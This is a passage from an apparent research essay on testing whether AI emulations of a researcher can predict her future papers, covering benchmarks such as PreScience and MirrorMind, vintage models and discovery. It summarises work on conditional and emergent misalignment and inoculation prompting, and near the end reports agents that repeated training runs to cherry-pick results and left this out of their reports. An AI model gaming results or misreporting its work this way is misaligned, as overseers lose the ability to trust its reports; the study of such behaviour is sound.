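The gain is the score with the person's record minus the score with the field's literature alone. For a tester who scores by probability, the gain on one target paper, in bits, is

gain = log₂ p(paper | field and record) − log₂ p(paper | field)

In the earlier example, Okello's abstract came to 912 bits under the field model and 900 under the emulation, so the gain is 12 bits. A tester who counts matches gets the gain by subtracting the field baseline's match rate from the emulation's. If the emulation matches 30% of the target papers and the baseline matches 25%, the gain is 5 percentage points.

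Giving a model the researcher's record can also make its predictions worse. In the keyword task from *MirrorMind*, a model saw the title and abstract of one paper by a scientist and had to pick the keywords of that scientist's next paper from ten sets. The wrong sets came mostly from the same journal or conference, or from papers that the first paper cited, so knowing the field was not enough. GPT-4o-mini was right 52.3% of the time without the scientist's record. Its accuracy fell to 49.0% with the record stored in mem0, a general-purpose memory system, and rose to 55.0% with MirrorMind's own memory system. There were only 151 questions, so the rise is only four more right answers and could easily be luck.

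A prominent researcher is harder to separate from her field. If half the people who study probes took up the subject because of Okello, the field's literature already contains much of her thinking, so the gain will understate how much the emulation has learned about her. Removing her papers from the field model's training text only partly solves this, because other people's papers describe and extend them.

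### What to compare the emulation with

One way to build a field baseline is to use the prompts in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* A model first summarizes papers from before the cutoff month in about eight sentences, covering the main themes, methods and open problems. It then forecasts research ideas from that summary. To build a baseline for Okello, the tester could use the same prompts on papers about probes, leaving hers out.

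A persistence baseline can be a simple program. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) describes one that averages the embeddings of an author's earlier papers, giving recent ones more weight, and ranks 4,026 later papers by how close they are to that average. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the author's own paper, averaged over 4,777 authors, was about 0.083. Ranking the right paper twelfth every time would give the same score, and a random order would score about 0.002. Using only the titles of the earlier papers cut the score to 0.048, while adding information about co-authors made no real difference. If an emulation of Okello cannot beat such a program, its score is no evidence that it captures anything about her beyond her usual subjects.

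The tester can swap in another author's record to check whether the emulation is ahead only because it has read more about probes. Pandey and colleagues did this when they predicted the sources of a researcher's next paper, and predictions from the researcher's own history were more than six times as good as those from similar researchers' histories. The advantage also held for works that authors, asked after publication, said had shaped or inspired the paper. One search program ranked at least one of those works in its top 100 for 52% of 1,633 papers. When the team counted only works the author had never cited before, the figure was 30% of 904 papers.

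The tester could build emulations of three of Okello's colleagues in the same way as hers and have each predict her next papers. If the colleagues' emulations predict those papers as well as hers does, hers has learned the subject but little about Okello herself.

Forecasts by people who know the researcher are harder for an emulation to beat. A longtime colleague of Okello's knows about her abandoned drafts and the questions she keeps returning to. Okello's own forecast would also show how much of her later work was still undecided. If she can name only one of her next three papers, the tester shouldn't expect the emulation to name all three. These forecasts belong in a prospective test, because she and her colleagues can't forget what she has already published. No published study seems to have compared an emulation with such forecasts.

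### The tasks in PreScience

*PreScience* is the largest test that bears on the gain for whole papers. It covers 97,820 AI papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between October 2023 and September 2025. Models may learn from the 44,984 papers of the first year and are tested on the 52,836 of the second. With key references and the authors' earlier publications, the collection contains 502,000 papers. Each paper has about three key references, which a program from the Semantic Scholar database picked as most central to the paper's contribution.

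The benchmark has seven tasks:

| Task | What the model gets | Measure | Simple baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the title and abstract | Key references | LACER (1 to 10) | 4.31 | 5.86 |
| Rank likely co-authors | First author | nDCG | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Rank likely key references | All the authors | nDCG | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Rank earlier papers that others will cite alongside this one | The finished paper | nDCG | 0.12 | 0.38 |
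| Predict citations in the first year | The finished paper, its key references and authors | Correlation | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Predict the change in a topic's share of papers | Earlier papers | R² | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Predict the same for a pair of topics | Earlier papers | R² | 0.19 | 0.19 |

LACER is the similarity grade from an LLM judge. nDCG gives more credit for right answers near the top of a list and is 1 for a perfect order. R² is the share of the variation that a forecast explains. The simple baseline for the first task copies one of the key references, and the co-author baseline counts past joint papers.

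The first task is closest to what an emulation has to do. GPT-5 scored 5.64 with only the key references. Adding some of the authors' recent papers raised the score to 5.72, a gain of 0.08 on a ten-point scale. Adding up to ten related papers by anyone gave 5.59, so extra reading on the subject doesn't explain the gain.

The evidence for even this small gain is not strong. Each average has an uncertainty of ±0.06, so the two ranges overlap, although a paper-by-paper comparison would be more precise. The comparison used the full test set according to the main text, but 500 papers according to the appendix.

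The best score, 5.86, came from an agent that had the authors' names and could search the whole earlier literature, including their papers. Its gain of 0.22 therefore mixes knowledge of the authors with knowledge of the field.

GPT-5 also had very little information about each author, because the prompt included at most three recent papers per author and 15 papers in all. An emulation trained on all 88 of Okello's documents might gain much more.

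### How much the references give away

The authors' papers may also have added little because the key references already revealed much of the answer. One target paper, from September 2025, finds a direction in a model's internal numbers that marks questions the model can't answer from the text it has. Its six key references include a study of how models internally represent true and false statements, another that looks for internal signs of unanswerable questions, and several collections of test questions. From these, the GPT-5 agent predicted a paper on "answerability directions" and scored 9 out of 10. That is impressive given that its training data ended about a year before the paper appeared, but the six references had already narrowed down the topic and method.

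In another experiment, on 984 papers, GPT-5 scored 5.62 with the key references and 4.74 with the same number of references picked at random from the paper's full list. Knowing which three or so references mattered most therefore added 0.88 points, eleven times the gain from the authors' earlier papers. With the full list, about 35 references per paper, the score rose to 6.89. Nobody could have had this information at the cutoff date, because a reference list comes from a finished paper.

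Every prompt that included the authors' papers also included the key references, so the results don't show how much the papers would add without the references. They would probably add more, since they help narrow down the subject and the references already do that.

### Choosing the references and the co-authors

An emulation of Okello would have to choose its own starting points. In the third task, a program is given the authors' identities and publications, then ranks all the earlier papers in the collection by how likely they are to be key references. For a paper with three key references, a strict measure called R-precision is the share of the program's top three guesses that are right. The best system, another GPT-5 agent, averaged 7% on 500 papers. Ranking papers by how often the authors had cited them before gave 5%. References the authors had never cited were especially hard to predict.

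Pandey and colleagues counted a hit when at least one of a program's 100 guesses was right, which helps explain why their hit rates of 30% to 37% look much better than these results. Both sets of results suggest that a researcher's record helps locate the right area of the literature but doesn't identify the particular papers that will matter.

Co-authors are easier to predict because people tend to keep working with the same colleagues. When Ai2 announced *PreScience* in February 2026, it reported that counting past joint papers beat all of its more complex methods. A later version of the paper adds a program that a Claude agent designed in 12 hours. The program raised nDCG from 0.40 to 0.49, but it still starts from past joint papers and then moves on to the co-authors' own co-authors.

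Every baseline had a hit rate close to zero for pairs who had never worked together. If Okello's move to tracing bad behaviour back to training documents began with a new collaborator, these methods would probably not have named that person.

### A simulated year of papers

*PreScience* also chained three of the tasks together to simulate a year of AI research. Starting from the literature at the end of September 2024, the program generated roughly 250 papers a day. For each one, it assembled a team of authors, predicted the key references and had GPT-5 write a title and abstract from those references. It added each day's papers to the literature so that later ones could build on them. *PreScience* ran the simulation six times and compared the results with the real papers from the same year.

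The simulated papers resembled one another more than the real ones did. They also became less novel as the year went on when the team compared them with the growing literature, which included earlier simulated papers. Their novelty hardly fell when the team compared them only with real papers from before the simulation. GPT-5's papers were therefore becoming more like its own earlier papers, not more like the older real ones.

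The simulated teams and reference lists were more varied than the real ones, so the sameness probably came from the writing step. An emulation built on a general model may produce much the same paper whoever it is supposed to imitate. But GPT-5 wrote from the predicted references alone, so the simulation doesn't show whether each team's earlier papers would have helped. A tester could find out by giving the model a colleague's record in place of Okello's. If the abstract barely changes, her record has had little effect.

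### Matching papers to professors

In their benchmark, Proof of Time, Ye and colleagues give a model files of professors' publications from 2021 to 2024 and ask about the professors' work in 2025. In 73 questions, the model names a professor's field. In 76, it matches a professor to a 2025 paper shown without its authors' names, choosing from four candidates and "none". (The team's descriptions differ on whether the candidates are papers or professors.) In another nine, it names the field of a set of recent papers.

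Without tools, the models averaged close to zero on these tasks. When they could search the files and run programs, with up to 50 messages per question, they averaged about two-thirds. In a post about the work, Ye and colleagues put the gain at about 60 percentage points and say tools are critical for searching through publication histories.

The gain reflects more than access to the professor's record. Models without tools couldn't see the record, but that alone can't explain why they scored below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. They may have declined to answer or given answers in the wrong form. A fairer test would put the professor's record in the prompt for one group of questions and another professor's record in the prompt for a second group.

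Some of the 2025 papers may also have been in the training data. Ye and colleagues use January 2025 as the cutoff for every model they tested except GPT-5.2, but *PreScience* lists May 2025 as the training cutoff for one of those models, Claude Opus 4.5. That model could have seen papers from early 2025 with the authors' names attached.

Even a clean result would be weak evidence that a model can predict papers, because recognising a person's paper is much easier. To recognise it, the model is given the finished abstract, and one distinctive detail, such as an unusual dataset, may be enough to answer correctly. To predict the paper, the model has to come up with the subject, question and method itself. Choosing correctly from five equally likely options takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. In *Priced Guidance*, the best model typically needed about 70 bits of help to reach a paper's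 central idea.

The difficulty also depends on how similar the wrong answers are to the right one. Okello's paper on truth probes is easy to pick out if the other candidates are about speech recognition and machine translation, but much harder if they are all about probes.

The main task in *MirrorMind* replaces the candidate papers with summaries written by a language model, which should also hide much of each author's style. The researcher's record still raised accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points. This is probably the best published estimate of the gain for individual scientists, but it applies only to recognising the next paper among ten.

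### How many papers a test needs

Suppose the tester shows an emulation five abstracts, one by Okello and four by colleagues, and asks which one she wrote next. The tester repeats this for n papers. The probability of getting at least k right by guessing is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) × 0.2ⁱ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i papers from n. With 20 papers, a guesser gets at least seven right 8.7% of the time and at least eight right 3.2% of the time. The emulation therefore needs eight to beat chance at the usual 5% level.

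The last column of the table shows how often the emulation would pass if its true accuracy were 40%, twice the accuracy of guessing.

| Papers | Right answers needed | Guesser passes | 40% emulation passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 2.0% | 27% |
| 20 | 8 | 3.2% | 58% |
| 50 | 16 | 3.1% | 90% |

With 20 papers, a useful emulation would fail the test about four times in ten. At three papers every two years, Okello would need 13 years to write 20 papers and 33 years to write 50.

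Showing that the emulation beats the field baseline takes even more papers than showing that it beats chance. When both models answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help to tell them apart. Suppose only the emulation is right on 20% of the papers and only the field model is right on 8%. The tester would need well over 100 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting that 12-point gain, which is about the same as the larger of MirrorMind's gains.

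One solution is to pool results from many researchers. Fifty researchers with three papers each would provide 150 comparisons. Pooling could show that the method of building emulations works on average, but it wouldn't show that Okello's emulation is a good one.

Scoring by probability makes better use of a few papers because it records which model did better on each paper and by how much. Suppose the emulation's gain averages 8 bits per paper, with a standard deviation of 12 bits. For nine papers, the standard error is 12/√9, or 4 bits, so the average is two standard errors above zero, just enough to count as a real gain at the 5% level. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have published how much such gains vary from paper to paper.

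### Co-authors and AI assistance

The average paper in *PreScience* has about five authors. If a student proposed the study of probes in other languages and Okello only supervised it, a faithful emulation of Okello might never suggest it. In their main test, Pandey and colleagues try to reduce this problem by predicting only papers that list the researcher last. But a last author who heads the group may have chosen the general subject and left the specific question to someone else. Being listed last also means little in fields that often list authors alphabetically, such as mathematics and economics.

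The tester could ask Okello who proposed each project, then report the results for her own ideas separately. Blog posts she wrote alone would be cleaner targets than papers, and there would probably be more of them. The tester could also build emulations of her co-authors. If a student co-author's emulation predicts a paper better than Okello's does, the idea may have been the student's.

AI assistance also makes it harder to tell who did the work. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month before the cutoff in Okello's test, so she could have used a chatbot for any of her target papers. If she only used it to polish her abstracts, both the emulation and the field model will assign them higher probability, because their wording will be more typical of a language model. Comparing the two should cancel much of this effect.

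Comparing the emulation with the field model can't correct for a chatbot's influence if Okello gave the chatbot her earlier papers and asked it what to study next. An emulation built on a similar model might make the same suggestion, because it has the same papers and similar tendencies. The field model would lack her papers, so the tester would record a gain even if Okello would never have had the idea herself. The tester should ask her which ideas began with a chatbot and leave the resulting papers out of the main score. An earlier cutoff, with target work from before the end of 2022, would largely avoid the problem, but the emulation would have less of her work to learn from.

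## Can a model with old knowledge reach a discovery that broke with it?

No vintage model seems to have reached such a discovery yet. In the best-known attempt, a model trained on pre-1900 text gave one answer that resembles the modern idea of light and many that were wrong. But the vintage models tried so far are small. Much larger models with modern knowledge solved long-open mathematical problems in 2026, so these failures don't show that language models can't go beyond what they have read.

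Most of the forecasts described so far stay within known concepts, but anyone who emulates an alignment researcher presumably hopes for a few ideas that nobody would have predicted from trends in the field.

### The 1911 test

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed what people now call the Einstein test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would accept success as proof of artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

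In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter and energy curve space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest path through them. Newton had described gravity as a force that acts across empty space.

A model could pass this test without resembling Einstein. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts how Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations in 1913. They wrongly concluded that these equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak, and published a set of ten complicated ones instead. Einstein took two more years to correct the mistake. A faithful emulation of him with a 1911 cutoff might well make a similar one. A model that went straight to the correct equations would pass Hassabis's test but fail a temporal holdout test whose target was the 1913 paper. In 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert was racing Einstein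 to the answer, so a model that reasoned like Hilbert could also pass Hassabis's test.

The two tests are still connected. If a model can't reach general relativity by any route, fine-tuning it on Einstein's early papers probably won't change that.

A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects on anything nearby. This is the equivalence principle, the starting point of general relativity. Einstein had published it by 1908, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. The training data for a model with this cutoff could therefore include Einstein's own account of the central idea. The model would still need to find the mathematics of curved space, which Einstein took up only in 1912. A cutoff at the end of 1906 would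 test whether a model could come up with the idea on its own.

### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, chose an even earlier cutoff. Hla trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, aiming to have it arrive at quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) describes the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily* based on a *Nature* news feature.

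Hla gave the model accounts of phenomena that physicists of the time could observe. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. In response, the model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses. This resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light carries its energy in separate packets, now called photons. But most of the time, the model wrote plausible sentences in the style of old physics texts without working out how the phenomena were related.

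The near-hit is also less close than it looks. Einstein's proposal included a rule for the energy of each packet, which gives the greatest energy an electron can leave with:

K = hf − W,

where f is the light's frequency, h is a constant and W is the energy needed to free an electron from the metal. The rule explains why faint violet light can free electrons from a metal when bright red light can't. A remark about pulses explains nothing of the kind. Nor did the model have to invent the idea, because Newton had treated light as a stream of particles, and in the 1890s George Stokes explained X-rays as irregular pulses in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Applying one of these ideas to the photoelectric effect would be a reasonable step for a physicist in 1900, but it would stay within the physics of the time.

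The prompts gave the model a lot of help. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations, and a prompt about the photoelectric effect picks out one that later proved important. In 1902, after the cutoff, Philipp Lenard reported the most puzzling fact about the effect, that brighter light does not give the electrons more energy. Any prompt that mentions this gives the model a later discovery.

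For general relativity, Hla supplied Einstein's elevator thought experiment, which illustrates the equivalence principle. A physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space lets go of some objects. The floor rushes up to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. The story already compares gravity with acceleration, so Machina Mirabilis did not have to produce that comparison itself, but it still did not reach general relativity.

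A tester could estimate how much such prompts reveal by mixing in puzzles with ordinary explanations. In 1903, for example, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which turned out not to exist. If a model proposed new physics for N-rays as readily as for the photoelectric effect, an occasional near-hit would not be evidence of insight. The tester should also ask each question many times and report how often each kind of answer came up.

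### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that we should expect failures like this because language models lack one of the kinds of reasoning that discovery needs. The argument starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, a scientist starts from experience, jumps to a set of basic assumptions (axioms), deduces their consequences and checks these against experience. Zahavy claims that language models cannot make the jump to axioms.

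1. There are three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case: probes fail on negated sentences, this sentence is negated, so the probe will fail. Induction gets a rule from many cases: fifty probes failed on negated sentences, so probes generally do. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising: this probe failed, so perhaps it was responding to the word "not" and had never detected truth at all.
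2. Language models are good at induction and are quickly getting good at deduction, as their results in mathematics show.
3. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because there was hardly anything for it to correct. Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well. The one known exception was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers blamed that on an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. The measurements of starlight that confirmed Einstein's theory came years after he published it.
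4. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction starts from axioms and Einstein needed new ones.
5. The new axioms therefore came from abduction. Einstein found them by imagining what a falling person would feel, not by manipulating words or symbols.
6. Language models have only text to work with and no physical experience to draw on, so they can't do the same.

Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it the physical assumptions that Einstein had in 1915, and might catch the error that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years. It might also notice the conflict between Newton's physics and the theory of electromagnetism, much as a program finds a bug in code. But Zahavy doesn't think it could find the right new assumptions to resolve the conflict. If so, a model could pass the 1911 test largely by the kind of reasoning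 Zahavy thinks it can do, since the equivalence principle was already in print.

The third step understates the role of observation. Experiments had shown that all bodies fall at the same rate to within about one part in a billion. This is consistent with Newton's theory but is a coincidence in it, while the equivalence principle explains it. Mercury's orbit mattered too. By the summer of 1915 Einstein knew that his draft theory got it wrong, and that November he announced that his revised equations got it right. Zahavy is right that a program rewarded only for fitting data would have gained almost nothing by replacing Newton's theory. But a program could also be rewarded for removing coincidences and contradictions. Zahavy answers a similar objection by saying that Einstein's theories became more complicated before they became simpler, so a program that always preferred the simpler option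 would have stopped early. That argument rules out only searches that look very few steps ahead.

The last step is the weakest because no experiment supports it. Zahavy says that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few examples, already tests abduction. Language models now do well on such puzzles. But the puzzles don't involve physical sensation, which Zahavy considers essential to what Einstein did, so the argument depends on whether a thinker needs a body, or something like one. The books of 1900 contain plenty of descriptions of people falling, but it would take a test to show whether descriptions are enough.

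Zahavy's remedy is to give AI systems a simulated world to act in, where they could cut the elevator's cable and see what happens. The proposal is meant for the physical sciences, and Zahavy expects mathematics and computer science to need a different kind of simulation. The lack of a body would probably matter less for work like Okello's, because an AI system can directly run her experiments on language models.

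### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A set of experiments on planets gives some support to the worry that a model can predict very well without finding the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used orbits because the history is so clear. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, and his description predicted their positions accurately. Newton later found a law that explained the ellipses and also applied to falling apples and tides:

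F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

The team, from Harvard and MIT, tested whether a model that could do Kepler's job had also found Newton's law.

1. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on new systems.
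2. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, using a small number of correct values as examples.
3. They used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find out what law the model's predictions followed.
4. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems.

The search produced five different laws, all wrong. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. For comparison, the team gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search, run on that program's predictions, recovered Newton's law all five times, so the data and the search method were good enough to find it.

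A light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the model may not have been able to learn the masses from positions alone. The team partly addressed this by including two correct force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and its predictions gave another wrong law.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a model can predict well while understanding little. Models trained on the moves of past games nearly always proposed legal moves. When researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but its incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model seems to have kept track of only what it needed to predict the next move.

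The team also tried three general-purpose language models of the time: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the correct force for ten of them, and had to fill in the forces for the rest. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, but they didn't identify it as relevant to the task. This was a small test on five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

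### When a better design finds the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to the way the Harvard and MIT team had turned positions into tokens. The team sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the model had to learn the layout of space from examples. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not work out a force that depends on distance.

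Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the model plain numbers instead of tokens. They added random errors to the positions it saw in training, because otherwise small mistakes built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They also varied how many past positions the model could see.

With 100 past positions, the model behaved like Kepler. The properties of the ellipse could be read off its internal numbers almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), while the force came out less precisely (about 0.9). With only two past positions, the pattern reversed, and the force reached about 0.999. Newton's laws explain why two are enough. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

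2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that sees only two positions has little to fit a curve to, so the easiest way to make a good prediction is probably to calculate a.

This is good evidence that such models can represent a physical law, but weaker evidence that they can discover one. The researchers knew from Newton's laws that two positions would be enough, and they knew to look for force inside the model. All the planets in their main dataset orbited the same star, which made the force easier to learn than in the earlier study. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model never outputs the law, so another program would have to find it and write it down.

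The model with access to 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately than the one that had found the force, so a tester who judged them on accuracy alone would have chosen the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the first study, told *Nature* that AI systems should also be judged on how simple their theories are and how much they explain.

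### How much a small model's failure proves

None of this shows what a large vintage model would do, because nobody has one. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes talkie as one of the largest vintage models, and Machina Mirabilis is a quarter of talkie's size. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, Machina Mirabilis should have been trained on about 66 billion tokens, three times as many as it got, even before allowing for scanning errors.

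To help interpret such failures, the tester could hold back an 1890s physics textbook from the training data and then give the model its exercises. If the model can't solve problems that students of the time were expected to solve, its failure to invent quantum mechanics shows nothing about whether language models can make discoveries that break with existing knowledge.

Better scanning will help, but there may never be enough text from before 1911 to train a model as capable as today's best. Evans suggests having a model reinvent the transformer from earlier text, which is more practical because a model with a 2016 cutoff could learn from an enormous amount of web text. The transformer was a smaller break with the past than general relativity, but it is much closer to the sort of discovery an alignment researcher might make.

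### Proofs of open conjectures

The best evidence that language models can produce something new comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In October OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Leakage is not a concern here, because nobody had written down a solution that could have been in the training data.

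These results count against the view that a model trained to predict text can only repeat that text. Mullainathan calls the disproof of Erdős's conjecture a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some new abstractions, though small ones, rather than relying on brute force. Mullainathan adds that the disproof still combined ideas from the existing literature, and does not rank it with Einstein's work.

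A proof that has eluded people for decades usually needs a new idea, such as a definition nobody had thought of or a link to a distant part of mathematics. Zahavy already grants that language models can do deduction, and could reply that a proof is deduction. But finding the new idea looks a lot like abduction, even if each line of the finished proof follows from the ones before. The proofs therefore make it harder to believe that models can do deduction but not abduction, at least in mathematics.

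They don't show that a model can choose the problem. Erdős had already stated the conjecture precisely, and decades of attention had marked it as worth solving. The system also had a clear standard for success, since a proof is either valid or not. In an interview reported in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis made a similar distinction, saying that solving a conjecture is not enough and that AI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own.

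Developing general relativity involved both recognizing a problem and solving it. In 1907 hardly anyone thought that Newton's theory of gravity needed replacing, and seeing that it did was a large part of Einstein's achievement. By 1915 the problem was clear enough for Hilbert to compete with him to solve it. Today's AI systems have shown that they can solve problems people have already identified. A temporal holdout test can check whether a model recognizes a new problem itself, provided that the tester asks the emulation for Okello's next three papers without suggesting their topics. A collection of open conjectures can't check this, because somebody has to write down each conjecture before the model begins.

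## Can models reproduce recent AI research they have not seen?

Current models can guess many of the follow-up experiments in a recent AI safety paper if they know its main finding. They have done much worse at inventing a training method as good as a recent human one, or at answering an open research question. The tests in this section mostly cover work too recent to be in a model's training data, so researchers can run them on today's strong models instead of weak vintage ones. None of the tests uses a model built from one researcher's earlier work.

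### Guessing the rest of a paper

The study with the faulty memorisation check mentioned earlier hid most of the experiments in four AI safety papers and tested whether models could fill them in.

1. Claude Opus 4.8 split each paper into separate claims. One was the main finding, and the rest were either supporting claims, such as controls, or exploratory ones about why the effect happens.
2. It removed everything except the main finding and edited the abstract, introduction and appendix to match.
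3. Seven models read the shortened papers and proposed the missing experiments. Each proposal had to state what to change, what to measure and what a result would establish. The models made between 4 and 64 proposals at a time, with four runs at each setting.
4. Opus 4.8 compared the proposals with the hidden experiments. A match required the same change to the set-up but not the same predicted result.

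Suppose a model is given only the finding that Okello's English probes do worse in other languages, and a hidden experiment compares plain sentences with negated ones. If the model proposed that comparison, it would count as a match even if the model predicted no difference.

The table shows the results with 64 proposals per run.

| Subject of the paper | Hidden claims | Found by any model | Average for each model |
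|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model its intended values midway through training | 8 | 8 | 2.5 to 6.5 |
| Whether models notice words that someone else has put in their replies | 12 | 10 | 5.0 to 8.8 |
| How training text about AI affects a model's behaviour | 9 | 7 | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts | 7 | 2 | 1.2 to 2.0 |

The third column is a lenient measure, because seven models with four runs each could make up to 1,792 proposals per paper. Short lists of proposals are more informative. With four proposals, GPT-5.5 found an average of 2.2 of the eight hidden claims in the first paper, so more than half its proposals were right. With 64 proposals it found 6.0, which is fewer than one claim for every ten proposals.

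The team's main conclusion is that the share of hidden claims recovered varied more across papers (standard deviation 0.158) than across models (0.112). But without the last paper, it would have varied more across models, because the models recovered similar shares of the other three papers' hidden claims on average (55%, 52% and 45%).

Newer and stronger models did not clearly do better. Sonnet 4.6 averaged higher than Fable 5 on all four papers, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. One possible reason is that a strong model proposes good experiments that the researchers didn't choose, which count as misses.

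The scores also depend heavily on Opus 4.8, which chose the claims, judged the matches and was one of the seven models tested. When the team used GPT-5.5 to divide some papers into claims, they got 1.2 to 1.5 times as many. Dividing the papers differently would have changed the scores, and nobody seems to have checked Opus's judgments against those of human experts.

### The connection that no model made

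The hardest paper was *Conditional misalignment* (2026). It builds on the discovery of emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. The paper shows that common remedies may only hide the problem.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes. The models gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but gave some when the prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The seven models in the masking study were given this result and identified two of the hidden follow-ups. One follow-up varied the proportion of poisonous recipes, and the other tested whether further safety training would stop mentions of fish or the sea from triggering misaligned answers.

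The other five hidden claims involved inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the harmful training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are an evil assistant". The model should then learn to behave badly only when told to, and developers leave the instruction out in deployment. *Conditional misalignment* reports that this prevents general misalignment, but that cues resembling the training data or the instruction can still bring it back. None of the seven models proposed testing inoculation prompting, however many proposals they were allowed to make.

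Some of the models' training data may not have included the technique. It was named in October 2025, and Sonnet 4.6's knowledge reportedly ends in May 2025. But Opus 4.8, whose training data runs to about January 2026, didn't make the connection either.

The task may also have steered the models away from inoculation prompting. The models were asked for controls, extensions to other models and subjects, and deeper analyses, which all suggest staying close to the experiment shown. Masking may also have hidden the paper's subject, remedies for misalignment. A reader who knows that subject would find inoculation prompting an obvious remedy to try next, but one who sees only the recipe experiment may think the paper is about mixed training data.

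To see whether a hint would help, the team revealed one of the inoculation findings to GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In about a quarter of the 35 runs, the model then proposed the nearest extension, repeating the test with data that trains a model to adopt Hitler's persona. No model found either of the two most distant claims, one of which was that the problem is smaller when a model trains on text it wrote itself. So the models didn't fail only because they hadn't thought of inoculation prompting.

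Knowing who wrote the paper might have helped more. Daniel Tan, a co-author, had led a 2025 paper on inoculation prompting. An emulation of Tan with a cutoff at the end of 2025 would have been trained on that paper, which gives a good reason to connect the two subjects. This is only one case, and the connection is easy to see in hindsight, but it is a plausible example of a research choice that looks surprising given the field's literature and much less so given the researcher's own earlier work.

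The models suggested reasonable experiments of their own, though these counted as misses. GPT-5.5 proposed poisoning all the recipes except the fish ones, to check whether the effect depended on fish. Sonnet 4.6 proposed giving the trained model to someone who hadn't seen the data and asking them to find the trigger.

### Inventing a method as good as a human one

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test from the research group Epoch AI. Owen and Bye asked AI agents to invent a training technique that would improve a model as much as a recent human-invented method the agents had never seen.

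*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the human method, called SDPO. A model learning to write programs by trial and error usually receives a single score for each attempt, which doesn't show where it went wrong. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message. After an attempt, the model reads the feedback and reassesses the probability of each token it wrote. Training then moves the model's original probabilities towards the revised ones, so that it relies less on feedback in later attempts. SDPO doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher.

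GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had to beat a strong existing method using 3,000 GPU-hours and some starting code, without internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training. The figure falls to 15% if we count only the changes that the task allowed and compare scores after similar training times. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

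A tester who relied on the agents' own reports would have overestimated both agents. Both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look better because scores vary by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

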